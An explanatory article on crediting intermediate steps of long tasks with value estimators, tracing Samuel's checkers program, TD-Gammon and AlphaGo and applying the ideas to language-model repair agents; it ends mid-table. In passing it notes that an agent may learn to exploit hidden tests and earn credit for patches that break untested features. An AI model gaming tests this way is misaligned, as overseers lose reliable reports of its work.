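# Crediting intermediate subtasks with a value estimator trained on measured outcomes

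## The problem of crediting intermediate work

Credit assignment is the problem of determining how much each part of a long piece of work contributed to its success or failure. It arises when the work yields a single result at the end, such as a win or loss in a game or a pass or fail in a software test. Researchers have studied the problem since around 1960 in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical score. One method, well established in game-playing programs, is to train a model to predict the final result from an unfinished game, then judge each move by how much it changes the prediction. Researchers now also apply this method to the long tasks that language models carry out.

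Suppose a language model agent repairs software by issuing commands and reading their output. It starts with a bug report and a body of code, and works through three subtasks: it writes a script that makes the program fail as the report describes, locates the faulty function, and writes a patch. Tests that the agent never sees are then run on the patched program. The score is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

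Suppose a run ends in 0. The reproduction script was fine, but the agent settled on the wrong function and patched correct code. The simplest way to learn from this run is to assign the 0 to all three subtasks. That discourages the agent from writing reproduction scripts just as much as from picking the wrong function.

Some invented figures show how often this would happen. Suppose the agent reproduces the bug in 75% of runs. It then finds the right function 75% of the time with a working script, but only 25% of the time without one. A patch to the right function passes 90% of the time, and a patch to a wrong function passes 10% of the time by working around the fault. Overall, 60% of runs pass. Of the failing runs, 56% contain a good reproduction that is blamed for the failure. Failed reproductions occur in 12.5% of the passing runs, where they get a score of 1 like every other step.

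Over enough runs these mistakes average out. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learners turn feedback into better strategies, argues that a learner can credit a reward to every action that came before it and good actions will still come out ahead in expectation, though the estimate is much noisier. Suppose a better style of reproduction script raises the agent's chance of finding the right function from 75% to 80%. The pass rate then rises by four percentage points. With only pass-or-fail scores, it takes roughly 1,000 runs of each style before that difference is two standard errors from zero. The essay tentatively adds that the averaging also seems to require meeting the same situation repeatedly, which is unlikely with bugs in real code.

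Real repairs are also much longer than three subtasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt that long fails, equal credit penalizes a wrong command at turn 3 only as much as each of the dozens of correct commands after it. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation but acknowledges that it works for shorter runs.

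### Minsky's statement and Samuel's checkers program

The usual statement of the problem comes from Marvin Minsky in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes him: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem is to distribute the credit among them. An equal split would do if every decision contributed independently of the others, but in the repair they don't, since a well-written patch is worth very little in the wrong function.

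Pignatelli and colleagues find that the many later paraphrases of Minsky agree informally, but that the mathematics of credit remains poorly understood. They attribute the difficulty to feedback that is late and noisy and contains little information about causes, so a lucky success looks like a deserved one. They illustrate this with a small decision problem in which the first move alone determines whether the reward comes. A learner that sees only the ending cannot tell from a single run that the later moves are irrelevant.

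Arthur Samuel of IBM had already faced this problem in a working program. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. The program scored a position by adding up weighted features, which were its lead in pieces and 16 others from a list of 38. It learned by adjusting the weights during the game, without waiting for the result. To do this, it saved its score for a position and, at its next turn, compared that score with a new one obtained by looking several moves ahead. Samuel called the difference "delta". A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, and the program shifted its weights accordingly.

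The program was checking its scores against its own later scores, so the two could match without being useful. A formula that counted the squares on the board, for example, would always give matching scores but would be useless for choosing a move. To guard against this, Samuel fixed the term for the lead in pieces by hand and did not let the program alter it. For an estimator that learns from measured outcomes, the actual results serve as the safeguard instead.

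Samuel's program also misassigned credit. It ignored small deltas, so it learned only from positions where the score jumped. As a result, it credited the positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the earlier positions that had prepared for them. To correct this, Samuel extended the comparison back over more moves until delta was large enough to count. He admitted that the program might now credit a position too early in the chain. After this and several other changes, the learning version won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of its first 28 games against a version whose weights stayed fixed during each game. Before the changes, it had won 16 and lost 12. Samuel warned that the two records were not strictly comparable, partly because of a programming error.

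In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) identified Samuel's program as the earliest use of a general method that trains each prediction on its difference from the next prediction instead of its difference from the final result. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo later used learned predictions of the winner to play backgammon and Go at a high level.

Other early schemes for passing credit backwards did worse. John Holland's classifier systems consisted of many small rules that could activate one another. A rule that produced a good result received credit and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* recounts that this led to parasites, rules that accumulated credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves, because the scheme credited rules that came before a success whether or not they had helped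 produce it.

### States, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for the quantities involved. Pignatelli and colleagues' definitions allow for rewards along the way, but they become simpler when there is a single score at the end, as in the repair.

A *state*, s, is everything on record at a given point that bears on how the task will end. In the repair it includes the bug report, the code as it now stands, and the scripts and output so far. A *policy*, π, is the rule that chooses what to do next in each state, which here means the agent itself, with its model, settings and tools. The *measured outcome*, R, is the final result as a number: 1 if the hidden tests pass, 0 if they don't. The *value* of a state is the measured outcome to expect if the policy carries on from there:

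V(s) = E[R | s, then follow π]

Since R is either 1 or 0, the value of a state in the repair is simply the chance of passing the tests. The invented odds above give these values:

| State of the repair | V(s) |
|---|---|
| Nothing done yet | 0.60 |
| Bug reproduced | 0.70 |
| Attempt to reproduce the bug failed | 0.30 |
| Agent has settled on the faulty function | 0.90 |
| Agent has settled on a wrong function | 0.10 |

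The 0.70, for instance, is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10.

The *action value* is the same expectation with the next choice held fixed:

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, choose a, then follow π]

Suppose the agent has reproduced the bug. Half the time, it then steps through the program with a debugger, which leads to the right function nine times in ten. The other half of the time, it searches the code for the text of the error message, which leads to the right function six times in ten. The debugger then has an action value of 0.82 and the text search 0.58. Their average, 0.70, is the value of the state.

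The *advantage* of a choice is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So the debugger has an advantage of +0.12 and the text search −0.12. The advantage is a measure of how good the choice is before luck affects the result. One debugger session in ten ends at the wrong function, and the value of the state then drops from 0.70 to 0.10 even though the debugger was the better choice. In the other nine, the value rises by 0.20. These changes average +0.12, which is the advantage. The change in value on a single run is therefore a noisy estimate of how good the choice was.

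### From predictions to credit

The proposed method learns those values by training a model, called a *value estimator*, on many finished runs and their final scores. The model predicts the final score from the state partway through a run. A subtask's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. In the failed run described earlier, accurate estimates would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 with the reproduction script, fall to 0.10 with the wrong function, and fall to 0 with the tests, giving credits of +0.10, −0.60 and −0.10. Most of the blame goes to the step that went wrong, and the reproduction script gets a little credit even though the run failed.

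This also cuts the noise. Developers could compare the two styles of reproduction script using the estimate right after the agent settles on a function, before chance in writing the patch affects the result. With accurate estimates, roughly 560 runs of each style would give as precise a comparison as 1,000 would without them. The reduction is modest because little happens between choosing the function and the end of the task. It is larger when more unrelated chance events occur between a step and the end. The estimator needs its own finished runs to train on, but the same estimator can be used for many comparisons.

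Samuel used the difference between two estimates to correct the earlier one. Here the difference also gives feedback on the work done between them. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes this second use as *actor-critic* learning. The "critic" learns to predict the expected value, and the "actor" is a policy that learns from the critic's estimates.

"Actor-critic" is one of several names for this approach, none of them standard. People who build game programs speak of an evaluation function or a value network. In work on language models, the nearest common term is *process reward model*, a model that scores each step of a solution, though some of these models learn from human judgements and don't predict results. Zhang searched the literature for "credit assignment", "process reward", "reward decomposition", "turn-level reward" and "advantage redistribution", and collected 69 papers from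 January 2024 to July 2026, many of which use quite different methods.

As a form of supervision, the proposal falls between scoring only the result and having people judge every step. Scoring only the result costs little and requires no opinion about how to fix a bug, but it doesn't distinguish between steps. Human judges can direct feedback to the right steps if their judgments are correct, but this requires paying experts to read 64 turns of terminal output. A value estimator is trained on results but scores individual steps, so nobody has to specify that reproducing a bug is good practice. If runs with a working reproduction script pass the tests more often, the estimates will come to reflect that, but they will also reflect the tests' flaws.

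### What has to be true for this to work

The method rests on five assumptions, and an ordinary software repair can break any of them.

1. The outcome can be measured often enough. An estimator needs many finished runs, some good and some bad. Tests that take a few minutes can supply them. A research project that takes three years to succeed or fail probably can't.

2. The state records what matters. Two repairs may have identical transcripts while one of them runs with an outdated library that the transcript never mentions. The estimator has to give both the same value. Zhang shows that hidden differences of this kind can do worse than add noise: he constructs two situations with identical logs in which the same action helps in one and does harm in the other, so that no analysis of the logs alone can tell which is which.

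3. The estimates hold for the policy in use. A value always belongs to some policy. If a weaker agent's patches to the right function passed only half the time, a reproduced bug would be worth 0.40 to it instead of 0.70. An agent that is still learning changes its own values as it goes, and old estimates go stale.

4. A change in the prediction reflects a contribution. Suppose the agent opens a file and the fault turns out to be a one-letter typo. The estimate jumps, mostly because the bug was easy all along. Zhang accordingly treats the scores of critics and process reward models as predictions, and would want a check against actual interventions or continuations before calling them causes.

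5. The measured outcome is the one people want. A patch can pass every hidden test and still break a feature that no test covers. The estimator would give full credit to the steps that led there.

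## How game programs value an unfinished game

A program can learn to value positions in two basic ways. In both, it nudges its estimate for each position it passes through towards a target, and only the target differs.

*Monte Carlo learning* uses the final result as the target for every position:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [R − V(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the position after t moves, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. *Temporal-difference learning* uses the estimate for the next position:

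V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The estimate for the last position has no later estimate to move towards, so it moves towards R instead. Researchers call the use of one estimate to train another *bootstrapping*.

Suppose a program passes through positions A, B and C and then wins, so R is 1. Before the game, its estimates of the chance of winning were 0.50 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.70 for C. With a learning rate of 0.1, Monte Carlo learning changes the estimate for A to 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55. Temporal-difference learning changes it to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.49. The same sums for B and C give:

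| Position | Old estimate | Monte Carlo target | New estimate | Temporal-difference target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.70 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |

The program won, yet temporal-difference learning lowered its estimate for A, because A led to a position with a lower estimate. That correction is right if the program wins only 40% of games from B and was lucky to win this one. If 0.40 is too low, the error in B's estimate pulls A's down too. More games fix this slowly. If the program won the same game over and over, the estimates for B and C would rise from the start, but the estimate for A would fall for three games and begin to rise only in the fourth, once B's estimate was higher than A's.

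### Mixing the two targets

A method called TD(λ) blends the two targets. For position A, it averages the later estimates and the result:

target for A = (1 − λ) V(B) + (1 − λ) λ V(C) + λ² R

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ = 0, the target is V(B), as in the temporal-difference rule above, and when λ = 1, it is R, as in Monte Carlo learning. When λ = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the estimate for A rises from 0.50 to 0.5125.

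A program doesn't have to wait for the end of the game to do this. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule in a form that a neural network can apply after every move:

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, where the sum runs over k = 1 to t

Yₜ is the network's estimate at move t, w is the set of adjustable weights, and the gradient ∇Yₖ is how much the estimate at move k changes with each weight. Each new difference between successive estimates corrects the current estimate in full, the one before it after multiplication by λ, the one before that after multiplication by λ², and so on back to the start. In the example, the differences are −0.10, +0.30 and +0.30. With λ = 0.5, the total correction for A is −0.10 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.125, which is again the gap between 0.50 and 0.625.

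The choice of λ trades bias against variance. In the software repair, the state with the bug reproduced has a value of 0.70. Its Monte Carlo target is either 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.46 over many runs. Its temporal-difference target is 0.90 when the agent then settles on the right function and 0.10 when it settles on a wrong one. The standard deviation of this target is only 0.35, because luck in writing the patch no longer adds noise.

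Suppose the estimator wrongly gives the right function a value of 0.60. The temporal-difference target then averages 0.475, and more runs won't bring it to 0.70 until the later estimate improves. Monte Carlo learning doesn't have this bias. In a long task, bootstrapping can remove more noise because more chance events lie between a step and the end, but an error near the end also has to pass back through more estimates.

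Sutton argued that temporal-difference methods make more accurate predictions in most real problems, while needing less memory and less peak computation. His proofs that the methods converge covered only special cases. Tesauro suggested starting with a large λ and lowering it as learning proceeds. This makes sense because a new estimator's later estimates are poor training targets. Generalised advantage estimation, now a common way to turn value estimates into credit, uses the same λ weighting.

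### TD-Gammon

Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed in the early 1990s, learned backgammon using TD(λ). Backgammon players roll dice and race their pieces off the board, and a player can send an opponent's lone piece back to the far end. The dice make it hard for a program to look far ahead, because each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, which gives several hundred continuations. A backgammon program therefore depends heavily on how well it judges the current position.

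The network took in the number of pieces at each point on the board. Its four outputs estimated how likely White and Black each were to win normally or to win a "gammon", which counts double. The program played both sides, scoring every legal option and choosing the one with the best expected result for the side to move. After each move it adjusted the network's weights by the TD(λ) rule, and at the end of the game it used the actual result in place of the next estimate.

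Training began with random weights, so the network played badly at first, and games often lasted several hundred or several thousand moves instead of the normal 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. Subtler play took tens of thousands of games. After 200,000 training games, a network with 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

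The versions that played the best humans also used input features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and version 2.0 searched two moves deep. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by 1 point over 40 games. Tesauro acknowledged that a few dozen games cannot settle who is stronger, because the dice add too much luck. Robertie judged that version 2.1 came within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players.

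Experts also changed how they played. For some opening rolls, nearly all of them had "slotted", which means moving one piece to a useful point and risking a hit. They had taught this for 30 years. TD-Gammon, which learned only from the results of games, rated splitting its two rear pieces higher. Analysts tested choices like this with rollouts, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. Splitting did better in the rollouts, and slotting almost vanished from tournaments.

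TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than many of the differences between good and bad moves. Tesauro found that the program still chose well because its errors were correlated. The positions it compared were only one move apart, so it misjudged them all by about the same amount and usually ranked them correctly. Credit for a subtask is also a difference between two estimates, but the errors are less certain to cancel. A large rewrite, for example, may change a code base so much that the estimator misjudges the two versions by different amounts.

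The dice also helped with training by forcing the program into varied positions and ensuring that games ended even when the program played at random. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions. In a game without chance, a program that trains against itself may keep to a narrow set of positions and learn a bad strategy that looks consistent within them. Tesauro expected programs for chess and Go to need an artificial source of randomness.

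### AlphaGo's value network

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 possible moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Before AlphaGo, many researchers thought a useful function for evaluating Go positions was out of reach.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) at Google DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Finally, they trained a separate value network to predict who would win from a given position if the improved policy played both sides. They used the value under their strongest policy as a substitute for the value under perfect play, which nobody can compute for Go.

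They scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and used Monte Carlo learning. The update moved the network's weights θ in proportion to

(R − v(s)) ∂v(s)/∂θ

where v(s) is the network's estimate. There was no bootstrapping.

The first attempt trained a value network on every position from complete human games played on an online Go server. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise the result of each game. It generalised poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games outside the training set.

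The researchers then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The training error rose because the network could no longer memorise results, and the gap between training and testing almost disappeared.

The number of games explains much of this. The human data held 29.4 million positions but came from only 160,000 games, so about 184 positions shared each result. The new data had roughly as many positions but nearly 190 times as many results. The new games were also played by the policy network instead of humans, so the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 doesn't measure the effect of the sampling alone. Anyone who trains an estimator on long tasks faces the same problem. For example, a thousand software repairs of 64 turns each yield 64,000 states but only a thousand results.

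Each self-play game had three phases:

1. The program picked a random move number between 1 and 450. Up to the move before it, the policy that imitated humans chose the moves.
2. At that point the program played one legal move entirely at random.
3. The improved policy played both sides from there to the end.

The program kept only the position just after the random move, along with the final result. The early moves and the random move added variety without biasing the stored position's value, because the improved policy made every move from that position on. Outside games too, a state can come from anywhere, but estimating its value under a particular policy requires that policy to finish the task.

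The researchers compared the value network with rollouts, which estimate a position's value by playing it out many times. The network was consistently more accurate than rollouts with a fast, weak policy. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the improved policy while using 15,000 times less computation.

During a game, AlphaGo used the value network inside a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. It judged each new position by averaging the network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout. On the Elo scale for rating players, this combination scored 2,890, compared with 2,416 for rollouts alone and 2,177 for the value network alone. Even the version without rollouts beat every earlier Go program. In October 2015, AlphaGo won a formal match 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion.

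The value network was also used, to a lesser extent, to assign credit to moves. When the researchers trained the policy from self-play, they first reinforced every move by the result R. In a second pass they used R − v(s) instead, so a win from a position that was already winning earned little credit. Silver and colleagues report only a small improvement from this.

### AlphaGo Zero and MuZero

A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues combined the policy and value networks into a single network that gives, for any position, a probability p for each move and a value v.

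*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay on the design, explains in simple terms that the output p learns to predict which move the whole program will eventually choose, and the output v learns to predict who will win when the program plays both sides.

The program chooses each move with a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus. Q is the average of the value estimates that earlier simulations found beyond that move. The bonus is larger for moves with a higher probability under p and shrinks as the search visits a move more often. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the resulting v in Q for every move on the path.

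After the last simulation, the program turns the number of visits to each move into a probability. Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The search finds that the second leads to better positions than it first seemed, and visits the moves 300, 1,200 and 100 times. The search probabilities are then about 0.19, 0.75 and 0.06. These become the new training target for p in that position. Once the game is over, the winner becomes the training target for v. The network minimises

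(R − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π stands for the search probabilities, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The final term penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. Better outputs make the next search stronger, which in turn gives better targets.

The program therefore learns moves from search, but it still learns values from the actual results of games, which keeps training from drifting. A reader's comment under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* points out that someone eventually wins each game, even if both sides play badly, so the predictions can't become completely detached from reality.

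The value estimates also have to be updated as the policy improves. Silver and colleagues trained only on positions from the most recent 500,000 games, and they let a new network generate games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. They chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random and added noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search, to get the variety that dice provide in backgammon. This doesn't cover every position, and later attacks on Go programs exploited some that self-play had left out.

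To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it estimated it would lose, so a wrong estimate could determine the result that was supposed to correct it. The researchers therefore had it play 10% of games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned were winnable.

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four, so much of the program's strength came from using the network's estimates to look ahead.

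AlphaGo Zero never goes back over a finished game to work out which moves deserved credit, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in his introduction to *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview with a robotics researcher who had rebuilt the program. Simple reinforcement learning must identify which of the 100,000 or more tokens in a language model's answer made it correct, while AlphaGo's search provides a better move to copy at every turn. Patel calls that move "strictly better", which is too strong, since Silver and colleagues say that search *usually* picks much stronger moves than the network alone. Search can also only be as good as the value estimates it averages.

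MuZero also searched without the rules of the game, which AlphaGo Zero had needed to work out which position each imagined move would lead to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained a network to predict the rewards, values and moves that would follow from imagined actions, and ran the search on those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In the board games, its value target was the final result. In Atari, where episodes are long and points arrive along the way, MuZero bootstrapped, unlike AlphaGo Zero. Its target was the points from the next few steps plus a later value estimate from the search.

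### What games supply and most work does not

All these programs played games whose results a computer could determine exactly, though even in Go this took some care. Human players stop when both agree who owns what, often long before the board is settled. A computer needs a rule that gives an answer for any final board, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with the unambiguous Tromp–Taylor rules, although they scored its matches by Chinese rules. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who helped to replicate the system, mentions endgame scoring bugs among the many bugs the team had to fix. Hidden software tests give results that are about as exact. The quality of a research paper can't be determined this exactly, and how to score it is a separate decision.

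The board also shows the program everything that matters, apart from a few facts about earlier moves that it can easily store. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Most work is more like poker in this respect. A record of a research project, for example, rarely includes what the researchers discussed over lunch.

A game program can return to any position and play on from it any number of times. Tree search depends on this, and so do the rollouts that backgammon players trust. A developer can do something similar with a software repair by saving a copy of the files and the running environment, but no one can copy a negotiation or a patient partway through treatment.

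Game programs also learn from a very large number of games. Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. Long tasks for language models are still far more expensive per result. At the 131,000 tokens per attempt mentioned earlier, 4.9 million software repairs, one for each game, would take about 640 billion tokens, plus the time to run the tests.

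Those games also came from the policy that the researchers were improving, so the value estimates could change with it, which historical records don't allow. AlphaGo Zero's designers found that a network trained on human games predicted the results of professional matches better than the self-taught network did, even though the self-taught program played much better Go. When Tesauro considered using temporal-difference learning for financial trading in 1995, he noted that a backgammon program can generate as many games as it needs, but a trading program may have only a fixed stock of past prices.

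## Choosing the outcome, marking off subtasks and training the estimator

A value estimator learns from pairs, each with a state and a number for how the task turned out. The rules of Go define both. For other tasks, developers have to decide what counts as the result, where each subtask ends, and how to assign a number to a state partway through.

### Choosing the outcome

Outcomes that a computer can check are the easiest to use. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact mathematical answers and tests of program code as examples. It contrasts these with creative writing and open-ended questions, where several answers may be good and a score from another model is only a proxy. A checkable outcome may still be too noisy, come too late or occur too rarely to learn from.

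Suppose the hidden tests in the software repair are flaky and give the wrong result 10% of the time, regardless of the patch. A state with a true value of 0.90 then has a pass rate of 0.82, and a state with a true value of 0.10 has a pass rate of 0.18. The gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.64, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many runs as with reliable tests. If the tests are wrong 25% of the time, it takes four times as many. In general, an error rate of e multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e and the number of runs needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)².

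More runs don't help when the errors depend on what the agent did. For instance, if slow programs time out and fail the tests, the estimator will learn that adding log messages is a bad step, because logging slows the program down.

Faulty outcomes are common even in cleaned data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value estimator on language models' attempts at mathematics problems. They started with 94,000 problems from a set already filtered for quality. Some required web browsing, which the models couldn't do, and others had answers that the checking program couldn't read. Removing these left 50,000 problems.

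Delay reduces the number of results that arrive each month and makes them out of date. If developers update an agent every week but need three months to find out whether its patches hold up in use, every result comes from a version about 13 updates old. AlphaGo Zero's designers avoided this problem by training only on recent games, which was practical because they could generate new games constantly. The agent's developers could switch to a faster outcome, such as the hidden tests, but the estimator would then predict test results, and an agent may learn to exploit the tests.

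When successes are rare, each run provides little information. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, estimating its success rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 attempts. Wang and colleagues ran 56 continuations for each problem and dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, about 10% of the total. This removed more faulty problems, along with problems that were too hard for the model. It can also bias the estimates for hard problems. If a problem has a true success rate of 1% and the continuations are independent, all 56 fail 57% of the time. When at least one succeeds, the measured success rate averages 2.3%, so the estimator trains on figures that are, on average, more than twice the true rate.

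### When failures carry almost no information

Rare success is the biggest problem when an attempt can fail for many reasons and the result doesn't show which one was responsible. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers prove in *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving* that this can make an easy task impractical. Their tasks are logic puzzles in which a program sets n variables to 0 or 1, one at a time, to satisfy a list of conditions. The program learns a value function that predicts whether a partly completed puzzle can still be solved.

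One large puzzle combines K small puzzles of K variables each, so it has n = K² variables. The program must set the first variable of every small puzzle before the rest. Each of these first variables has only one right setting, and the program starts with no preference between 0 and 1. After these K choices, it even receives the true value of its position, which is 1 if all K choices are right and 0 otherwise. A value of 0 doesn't show which choices were wrong.

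Pinon and colleagues show that the program needs at least 2^(√n − 1) attempts on average. With 20 small puzzles, n is 400, so the bound is 524,288 attempts. If a program got the same help on each small puzzle separately, it could settle each first variable in at most two attempts, for a total of at most 40.

They construct a similar counterexample for hindsight experience replay, a method meant to learn more from failures by treating the states a program reached as if they had been its goals. They also believe the problem extends to widely used methods such as AlphaZero, but don't prove it.

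The result depends on the program starting out no better than chance at picking the right settings. A language model usually starts out better than chance. If it gets each of 20 independent choices right 90% of the time, 12% of its attempts get all 20 right, which is enough to learn from. If it gets each choice right only 50% of the time, fewer than one in a million attempts get all 20 right.

A more detailed outcome also helps. Pinon and colleagues note that modern solvers for these puzzles easily solve the merged version because they work out which choices caused a conflict. Likewise, if an agent has to fix 20 unrelated bugs, its developers can record 20 test results instead of a single pass or fail.

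### Choosing the unit of credit

A developer can assign credit to units of very different sizes. For the software repair, the main options are:

| Unit | Number per attempt | Where it ends | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | About 131,000 | After each word or part of a word | Most tokens barely change the value |
| Reasoning step | Varies | At a blank line or another marker | A blank line may fall in the middle of an argument |
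| Tool call | About 64 | When the tool returns its output | One call may make sense only with the next few |
| Whole subtask | 3 | When a stated condition holds | Good and bad work inside it share the credit |

Larger units are easier to credit reliably. Suppose the estimator is typically off by 0.05 and its errors at different states are independent. The difference between two estimates is then typically off by about 0.07. That is small enough to detect the 0.20 rise in value from finding the right function, but not a 0.01 rise from a single command. If the errors partly cancel, as they did in TD-Gammon, smaller changes become detectable too.

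Dividing the work into smaller subtasks makes it possible to locate a mistake more precisely. If an agent runs 30 commands to search for a faulty function and picks the wrong function, assigning credit to the search as a whole penalizes all 30 commands. Treating each tool call as a subtask is a useful compromise because the system already records what happened before and after each call.

Reasoning steps work well as subtasks in short mathematical solutions but are hard to define in the long, repetitive reasoning of newer models. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their estimator to give a value after every token. When they used it to guide a model, they read the value only once every 4,096 tokens. Developers can likewise train an estimator on every state and read its estimates only at the subtask boundaries they choose.

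### Treating a subtask as one action

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the options framework, which gives a formal way to treat several steps as one action. An *option* has three parts:

1. a set of states in which it can start
2. a policy that chooses the steps while it runs
3. a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Locating the faulty function is an option in this sense. It can start once the agent has read the bug report. Its policy is the agent's way of searching, and it stops when the agent settles on a function. The value of choosing option o in state s is

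Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here k is the number of steps that the option takes, r₁ to rₖ are any rewards along the way, and s′ is the state in which it stops. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The repair has no rewards before the final score, and with γ = 1 the formula reduces to

Q(s, o) = E[V(s′)]

Searching for the function is therefore still worth 0.70 for an agent that has reproduced the bug, whether the search takes 3 commands or 30.

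This also speeds up one-step bootstrapping, which passes a result back one state per run. A result needs 64 runs to reach the first state over 64 turns, but only three over three subtasks. The framework also lets a program interrupt an option when another becomes more valuable. For example, if the reproduction script reveals the faulty function, the agent can skip the rest of its planned search.

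The rule for ending a subtask should use only information recorded by that point in the run. Suppose a developer reviews old repair runs and marks each search as finished when the agent first opened the file that a successful patch later changed. In many failed runs the agent never opens that file, so the presence of a boundary helps reveal the result. The estimator would look accurate on old runs, but nobody could place the same boundary in a run still in progress.

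### Learned subgoals

Developers can train a network to propose subtasks instead of defining every one by hand. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues did this in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*. They tested it on the Rubik's Cube, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and INT (a benchmark of inequality proofs).

The network learns to predict the state k steps after a given state in a known solution, with k = 3 for proofs and k = 4 for the two puzzles. When solving a new problem, the network proposes several such states as subgoals. A second model searches for a short sequence of moves that reaches each subgoal, and the program discards any it can't reach. A value function then picks the most promising subgoal, and the process repeats from there.

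The training solutions were easy to produce. For the Rubik's Cube, the researchers made 30 random turns from the solved position and reversed them. These solutions were longer than necessary but good enough to learn from. On all three tasks, with the same amount of search, searching through subgoals solved more problems than comparable methods that searched one move at a time. The researchers also solved proofs of 10 and 15 steps, while earlier work on the benchmark had considered proofs of 5 steps.

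The researchers hypothesize that subgoals help because value estimates are noisy. Suppose an estimator predicts the number of moves left and is typically off by two. Two states four moves apart are then much easier to rank than two states one move apart, where the typical error exceeds the difference. This hypothesis matches the argument for larger units of credit.

Unlike the value function in the software repair, theirs is trained to predict the number of steps left in a successful solution, counted as a negative number. Its training data therefore includes no failed attempts. This matters in Sokoban, where a box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out. The value function has no examples of such positions, which it would have if it were trained on both wins and losses.

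### Copying the final result back

Once the states are marked off, each needs a training label. Four methods are in use, and their costs differ widely. For a mathematical solution with ten steps:

| Method | Extra continuations | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the final result to every state | 0 | States from one run share the same luck |
| Run 8 continuations from each state | 80 | Few samples per state |
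| Bootstrap from the next estimate | 0 | Later estimates may be wrong |
| Split the score of an outcome reward model | 0 | The split follows from a formula, not from measured values |

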